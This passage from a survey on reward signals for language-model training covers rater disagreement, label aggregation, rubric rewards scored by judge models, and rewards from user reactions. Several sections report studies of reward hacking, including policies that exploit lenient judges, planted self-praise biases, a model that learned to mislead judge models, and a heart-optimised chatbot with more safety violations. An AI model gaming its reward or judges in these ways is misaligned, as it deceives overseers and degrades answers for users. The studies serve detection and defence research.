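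Jafari and colleagues conclude from this that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that no amount of calibration would remove it. The interviews make this plausible for boundaries, but part of that dispute may come from the rubric. It describes a 2 as a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that clearly states its role and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends care without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description. If raters had been asked separately whether a response includes this reminder and whether it recommends care, A and C would probably have given similar answers and disagreed only about whether the reminder is necessary.

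The negative alpha is probably due to psychiatrist C being much stricter throughout, with an average score of 2.13 against A's 3.82. C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C also gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists didn't rank the responses in opposite orders.

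The study is also inconsistent about its two harm scales. In the printed rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, but in the study's text, high scores mean more harm. The text therefore describes psychiatrist C, who gave the highest scores on both scales, as seeing the most danger. By the rubric, C saw the least, which doesn't fit the account of C as the strictest of the three.

Like kappa, the ICC is low when the responses differ little, even if raters disagree only moderately. Most of these responses scored well, with overall averages between 3.64 and 4.19, and a set with more bad answers might have produced higher ICCs. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study can't distinguish lasting differences between experts from inconsistency in each expert's own scoring. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession, and Jafari and colleagues present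 the study as an "existence proof" that needs repeating with other panels.

### What a larger panel would give

Averaging over more raters makes a score more repeatable. If one rater's scores have reliability $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For boundaries, a $\rho$ of 0.087 and three raters give 0.22, as in the study. To reach 0.75, which the guidelines call excellent, a developer would need 32 psychiatrists for boundaries, 12 for correctness and 8 for active listening. The figure for boundaries is uncertain because the confidence interval for the ICC corresponds to a range of 22 to 56 psychiatrists. The formula also assumes that the new raters resemble the first three.

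A reliable average may not match any rater's view. When psychiatrist A scores a response 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scores it 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a slightly over-directive answer. Neither psychiatrist thinks this describes the response. With 32 psychiatrists, the average would be stable, but it would largely depend on how many of them share C's standard.

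In training, the average might not even be a compromise, because GRPO uses only the drafts' relative scores. C gives nearly every draft the same score for boundaries, so the ranking would come almost entirely from A and B, and C's objection to nearly all the drafts would have no effect. A developer could avoid this by deciding whether an explicit reminder is required and then checking for it separately. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating, storing it with their ratings, and sending the responses they disagree on most for closer human review.

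### Clinicians who did agree

Experts sometimes agree more than this about mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases.

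The clinicians based their ratings on a form with 30 specific items, drawn from a rubric with criteria such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their ratings were spread across four categories, which lowers chance agreement. Two clinicians agreed about 83% of the time, almost the same rate as the models that judged legal answers, but their agreement after correcting for chance was about twice as high.

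This result weakens the claim that expert disagreement about safety is irreducible, but the two studies measured different things. The form settled in advance some questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, its rubric counts reminding the user of AI's limitations as best practice. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric. Their agreement shows that trained colleagues can apply the rubric consistently, but clinicians who reject its standards might not. Even among these six, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

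Calibration can raise agreement in other fields too. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation project, annotators repeated calibration rounds until their agreement stopped changing, and then reached a kappa of 0.68. Calibration removes misunderstandings, but it can also teach raters a shared convention. Jafari and colleagues kept their session short partly because they wanted independent professional judgements.

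### Estimating each rater's reliability

Raters differ in skill, so a simple majority may not be the best way to combine their votes. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates and the right answers together, without reference labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to preference data.

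The method can start by treating the majority vote as the answer to every comparison. It then counts how often each rater gives each label for each true answer, which produces a table called a confusion matrix. Using these tables, it recalculates the probability of each answer:

$$P(T = t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the label $y_j$ when the true answer is $t$. The new probabilities give new tables, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

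Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and both answers are equally common. The first rater votes for A and the others vote for B. The weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 80%, so the method picks A even though most raters voted for B.

Huang and colleagues add a second step and call the whole procedure Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. They discard pairs that the first step labels as ties and give the others a weight in training that grows with the consensus among reliable raters:

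$$s = 1 - H, \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right)$$

The entropy of the weighted vote, $H$, is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how steeply the weight rises. With five equally reliable raters and a $\lambda$ of 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair split three to two gets 0.51, so the split pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

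They tested this on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, and on HelpSteer2, which has 11,824. With DPO on MultiPref, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. It scored 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the consensus weights, so most of the gain came from the estimated labels. The win rate of a Qwen model trained in the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

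Some of the benefit may come from using less contested data. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Huang and colleagues also removed the pairs that raters said they were least confident about, which raised the Llama score to 45.2%, about half of the method's gain. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the ratings in the same position in the list as one person's. Each reliability score there may therefore combine several people's ratings. On MultiPref, many of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score can also result from too little data.

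The method assumes that every comparison has a true answer, that each rater's error rates stay the same, and that, once the true answer is known, one rater's vote gives no information about another's. The last assumption matters because the method estimates raters' reliability from their agreement. If two raters share a misconception and a third doesn't, the two will agree with each other, which makes the third look unreliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that most later versions keep the independence assumption, and proposes modelling the dependence between judges directly.

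With Kohli's nine models, Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the items right, slightly fewer than the 72.0% from a simple majority. Across four datasets, it recovered at most about a tenth of the accuracy lost to shared errors. For preferences, the first assumption can fail as well. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to force a single correct answer on each pair, but a rater who consistently holds a minority view still gets a lower reliability score.

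### Raters who change as they work

A rater's error rates may also change during a long session, as she tires or reads one distressing conversation after another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such changes. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

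Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters normally prefer a response, $f$ the share of ratings they give under strain, and $\delta$ the change in probability that strain causes. The average preference in the data is then:

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose strain affects 20% of the ratings and, in those ratings, makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a particular response. If they would normally choose that response 50% of the time, it wins 53% of its comparisons overall. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. The effect on the policy is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, training raises the odds of the favoured response over the other by a factor of $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3. A policy that started from an even split would then produce the favoured response in 77% of the cases where it produces one of the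 two. Adding more raters doesn't remove the bias if strain pushes them in the same direction.

Shared working conditions can also make a workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't change the expected bias of three points. These inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

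They make five predictions. The first is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. The other four concern the trained models. For example, the models should validate users unconditionally mainly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and they should be less likely to refuse when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. None of the predictions has been tested, and testing the first would require companies' internal rating records. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of a Tulu 3 model on 200 prompts, but only to check whether the proposed measures of style work. It couldn't show that strained raters caused any difference, partly because GPT-4o rather than people rated the new comparisons for that model's preference training.

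Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but there is little direct evidence about people who rank responses. The formulas show what would follow if strain shifted preferences, but they don't establish that it does.

Developers who keep rater identities and timestamps could look for drift in raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether choices shift with time on task or after a run of sensitive prompts, while controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Their hypothesis loses support if choices stay stable under those controls.

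Agreement statistics are a weak test for drift. When Bentley and colleagues checked their clinicians after 30, 60 and 90 conversations, alpha for all the ratings so far was 0.81, 0.78 and 0.77. This suggests little change, but the clinicians received feedback at each check, and each set of 30 conversations involved a different chatbot, so the effect of time can't be separated from differences between the chatbots. Alpha would also stay high if the clinicians became more lenient together. Having raters score some conversations both early and late would reveal such a shift, provided they didn't remember their first ratings.

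## Rubrics scored by a judge model

A rubric can split a broad quality, such as the boundaries that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed about, into separate yes-or-no questions. A judge model can then answer them for every response the policy samples, which would take people far too long.

### From criteria to a reward

Somebody first writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. A positive weight marks something the response should do, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. The judge model reads the prompt, the response and the list, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as follows:

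$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. A response earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it and a negative criterion's weight by not meeting it. The table shows the scores of two drafts of the medical summary on a four-criterion rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
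|---|---|---|---|
| States how much the drug lowered the risk of stroke | 4 | Met, earns 4 | Met, earns 4 |
| Names the most common side effect | 3 | Met, earns 3 | Unmet, earns 0 |
| States how long the trials lasted | 1 | Unmet, earns 0 | Unmet, earns 0 |
| Recommends a dose that no trial tested | −2 | Met, earns 0 | Unmet, earns 2 |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Draft A gets the higher reward even though it recommends an untested dose, because the rubric gives 3 points for the side effect and deducts only 2 for the error. A doctor might well rank the drafts the other way round. A better judge wouldn't help, because this one applied the rubric correctly.

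Under this formula, a blank page would earn 0.2 for avoiding the error. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics for scoring a model's replies, uses a different rule. It adds up the points for every criterion a response meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive points. Draft A then gets 5/8, draft B gets 4/8 and a blank page gets 0. The choice of rule makes no difference to GRPO, because for any one prompt the two sets of scores differ only by a shift and a change of scale.

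### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics. Training needs many more prompts than HealthBench covers, so developers often have language models write the criteria. Several of the experiments below train on RubricHub, a collection of rubrics that models generated from reference responses. Its medical rubrics average about 30 criteria each.

Quality varies across so many criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a RubricHub rubric for a simple question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common joint injury. Of its 16 criteria, one requires the answer to stay centred on the age range, while another requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. A third requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A correct two-sentence answer would fail more than half of the criteria.

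Researchers measure how well judges apply criteria by comparing their marks with those of human experts. The rate of agreement can mislead if most criteria are met, so Mahmoud and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". The F1 for "unmet" combines the share of the judge's "unmet" marks that match the experts' with the share of the experts' "unmet" marks that match the judge's. The F1 for "met" works the same way. If experts mark 90 of 100 criteria as met and a judge marks all 100 as met, they agree 90% of the time. But the judge's F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

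Three leading models reached a macro-F1 between 0.79 and 0.81 against medical and science experts, which Mahmoud and colleagues place within the range of agreement between human graders reported for HealthBench. On this evidence, a good judge model applies a given criterion about as consistently as people do. Agreement doesn't show whether the criterion belongs in the rubric, since a physician and a model can easily agree on whether a response contains the phrase "ligament laxity".

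### What training on rubrics has achieved

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, using rubric scores as the reward. Their best method scored up to 28% higher on a 1,000-question version of HealthBench than simple methods in which a judge gives one overall rating. This gain is relative, so a score of 0.25 would rise to 0.32. Rubric rewards also did at least as well as rewards based on reference answers written by experts, and rubrics helped smaller judge models match human preferences more closely. But HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, so a model trained to cover the points a rubric is likely to list has an advantage on it, even if its answers are no better in other ways.

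Rubric-like criteria can also come from human feedback. *RLBFF* extracts yes-or-no principles from people's written comments and uses them to train reward models. Wang and colleagues report that these models outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data. The RLBFF models scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, which test how well a model picks the better response. After training, users can choose which principles the reward model applies, whereas a Bradley-Terry model gives one fixed overall score.

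Not every comparison favours rubrics. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a rubric judge with an ordinary preference reward model and with simple program checks. For the checks, a language model picked out keywords from good reference answers and wrote short programs that test features such as length and formatting. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

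| Source of the reward | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Preference reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Program checks based on reference answers | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The rubric judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues chose as their example of a weak judge, so a stronger one might have done better. The program checks also need a good reference answer for every prompt. Still, the result shows that splitting quality into criteria doesn't guarantee a better reward than a well-trained preference model.

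### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of a rising rubric reward reflects real improvement. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on rubrics from RubricHub, using about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same criteria, but its grades were not used in the reward.

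Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of all the criteria it graded. Its false positive rate is higher because that rate is a share of only the unmet criteria.

As training changed the responses, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps which criteria the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

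| Field | Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under GPT-4o-mini, so larger models don't seem to avoid the problem.

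This share can rise even if the policy finds no new way to mislead the judge. Once the easy improvements are made, fewer of the new credits are genuine, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the total. The panel's scores are more direct evidence of what happened. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. Training on the weak judge therefore improved the model at first, but later gains in the training reward brought no further improvement.

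HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge and different rubrics, followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports 25%). With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 explain each error in one sentence and then sorted the explanations into three types.

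Cases where a draft met only part of a compound criterion made up 36.0%. Suppose a criterion requires the medical summary to name the most common side effect and state how often it occurred. The draft names nausea but gives no figure, and the judge gives full credit.

In another 34.6% of cases, the judge treated something implicit as if the response had stated it. For example, a criterion might require a summary to say that the trials excluded pregnant women, and the judge might mark it as met when the summary says only that everyone enrolled was over 65.

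The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, where the judge accepted a related idea or just the right topic. For example, a draft gets credit for saying that a drug lowered the risk of stroke when it only said that the drug lowered blood pressure.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were almost the same for both models and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should remove most errors of the first type, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. The exact percentages depend on how two language models described and sorted the errors.

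Because these errors depend on what a response contains, Cai and colleagues' corrections for random errors can't be expected to remove them.

### Deciding when to stop

If a weak judge's reward keeps rising after quality has peaked, that reward can't tell a developer when to stop training. Regular grading by a panel can, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write a response, and record the average log-probability per word fragment. They then remove the rubric from the prompt and compute the same average for the same response:

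$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.4. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's had already begun to fall. Each configuration had only one training run, so it's uncertain how reliable $\Delta$ would be elsewhere.

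In the same experiment, the untrained medical model already earned 0.75 from the panel when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice what the policy trained with the weak judge reached without it. The untrained model could already produce most of the content that the rubrics reward, but it was poor at selecting which points to include when the prompt didn't ask for them.

### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

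Even training with the strong judge produced a policy that other judges preferred only when they used the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the GPT-OSS-120B run with the model before training. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when comparing responses without them. In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

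| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for including things. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for criteria that call for a safety disclaimer, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and responses became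 almost three times as long.

Longer responses contained more false claims. For a given prompt, responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more claims of every kind, but meeting more criteria was only weakly associated with a higher share of false claims. The trained model may therefore have made many more claims while being about as accurate per claim. The number of errors matters more than the rate for a patient who acts on a single wrong sentence.

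The judges without rubrics also had instructions that favoured shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims, rate conciseness, and score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but judges given different ones might have penalised length less. The result shows that the rubrics and these instructions reward different things, but it doesn't show which model patients or physicians would prefer.

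The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Responses to those prompts also grew less, by about 1.7 times, so the difference in rubrics may not be the whole explanation. A stronger training judge also reduced this problem. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

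### A panel of models as the reference

Both findings rely on a panel of three language models, which may share mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against about 3,200 expert labels in each field. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, had a macro-F1 of 0.80 in both fields and matched the experts about as well as the panel's three models did. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right when it rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, and some of the 15–21% of rejected credits may be the panel's errors.

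GPT-4o-mini's figures were 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science. It was worse than the others, but by much less than expected from its agreement with the panel. The expert labels also covered responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against a rubric judge. A judge that grades ordinary answers well may do worse on answers from a policy that has learned, over hundreds of training steps, what judges accept.

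### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics are easy to exploit because they never change. If "well organised" earns credit at every step, a policy can learn to open every answer with a tidy list. Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The same reduced rubric applies to all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

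Suppose draft A is four points ahead of its group's average because of one criterion, and draft B is four points ahead because of four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both drafts keep a lead of two points on average. But draft A's lead is either four or zero, while draft B's is between one and three points in seven cases out of eight. In general, if criterion $k$ contributes $a_k$ points to a draft's lead and $f$ is the chance of removal, the variance of the lead is

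$$f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

This gives 4 for draft A and 1 for draft B. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them on two other test sets, ResearchQA and a hard subset of HealthBench. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model.

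| Test set | Criteria dropped | Best score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Stopping early would have helped far more, since the model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, well above the later average of either dropout run. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford frequent checks by a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per word as the training judge.

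The medical gains may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues report that dropout raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-Hard by up to three points, from 23.2% to 26.2%. But a second run with the same dropout setting averaged 23.1%, no better than without dropout. They ran almost every other configuration only once. The science gains are larger, at 2.1 to 7.0 points across three model sizes, and harder to explain as chance.

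Many rubrics contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens dropout. If two criteria require a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group together. This raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in single comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model whose two ordinary dropout runs differed by 3.1 points. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to about 0.9.

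Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group produced a score of 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. A criterion that the policy has just learned to exploit may separate responses very well, and giving it more weight then rewards the exploit.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins or which weakness of the judge caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a weakness of their own. One judge scores the response on the rubric, and a second looks for a chosen feature, such as praise of the response by the response itself. The policy's reward is the first score plus a bonus:

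$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers can track the two parts separately to see when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus.

Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on two datasets, with one of four features in each run: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. The policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. On a dataset of instruction-following tasks, the chosen words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was much rarer in good answers, and hacking began at step 478. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that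 it is most urgent to look for biases toward features that good answers already tend to contain.

The damage was sometimes severe. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, often did not reflect such damage. The instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 there, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

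Wang and colleagues also built an agent, a language model with analysis tools, that searches training logs for the point where hacking began. It receives the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread. The better of two versions found hacking in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the shortcut spread slowly and the true starting point was uncertain. Monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

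Each of these runs contained one planted bias that led to hacking. The results therefore don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on runs without hacking, or how well it would separate several biases at once. The agent also leaves the repair to the developer.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge model can write out its reasoning before it gives a score, but this takes much more compute. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it makes training safer. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large model served as the "gold" judge, in this case GPT-OSS-120B. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to predict its scores, some directly and some after reasoning. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for training policies.

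| Judge used in training | Krippendorff's alpha with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Reward hacking |
| The same with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion parameters, not taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Reward hacking |

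A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses predicted very little about how well it would work as a training reward. A judge without reasoning, given rubrics that the gold judge had written, agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did. But policies trained on it still learned to raise its scores while the gold judge's scores fell, so the rubrics alone were not enough to keep it from being exploited.

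The gold judge gave high ratings to the policy trained with reasoning judges, but when Liu and colleagues read its responses, they found that it had learned to mislead judge models instead of doing what users asked. Its responses also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, this eight-billion-parameter model beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

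The reasoning judges may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, since only judges that had learned from its reasoning led to high gold scores. A stronger judge's scores are therefore limited evidence in the other experiments too. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, something has probably gone wrong, but if both rise, the policy may have learned to exploit both judges. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still didn't detect it. They found the pattern by reading more than 100 of the responses themselves, all of which contained it.

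## Feedback from users of a deployed system

Users of a deployed product read far more responses than any research team could, and some users react to what they read. They give explicit signals, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, deliberately to judge a response. Implicit signals come from things users do for their own reasons, such as keeping an edit, complaining in the next message or coming back the next day. Both kinds of signal can have causes other than the quality of the response, and not every user provides them.

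| Signal | Kind | What else could cause it | Who doesn't leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Explicit | The user is saying goodbye, or the news was good | Satisfied users who simply move on |
| Thumbs-down | Explicit | The response was right but unwelcome, or rightly refused a request | Users who don't notice a mistake |
| Complaint in the next message | Implicit | The request was unclear, or the user has changed her mind | Users who give up and leave |
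| Kept edit | Implicit | Nobody checked the code, or the user abandoned the project | Users who received no edit |
| Continued conversation | Implicit | The answer failed and the user had to ask again | Users who got what they needed at once |
| Return on a later day | Implicit | Habit, or an employer that pays for only one product | Users with a single question |

Suppose a medical summary gives the wrong dose. A patient who can't spot the error finds the summary clear and gives it a thumbs-up, while a pharmacist who does spot it closes the page without rating it. The product records only the positive rating.

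### Hearts as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chat model to earn heart reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They tested the correlation by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of messages given a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. A similar rise in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who enjoy chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and come back more. A difference of 10 points is also very large, since only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart.

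They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it. Responses with hearts made up 10% of the examples, about a hundred times their natural share, so the model's scores are useful for comparing responses but not for estimating how often responses actually get hearts.

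Given a random response with a heart and a random one without, this model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two usually come from different conversations, so the model can do well just by recognising the conversations in which people give hearts, such as companionship chats. Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on reactions to individual responses can rank responses to the same prompt. They randomly removed one response from each pair in an existing set of paired ratings, and accuracy fell by only 3%. But because the removal was random, the prompt held no clue to the label, whereas the type of conversation in Meta's product is a strong clue.

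The reward model was good at predicting how users would react to a new chat model. Across ten earlier versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a policy is trained to raise it.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

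| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

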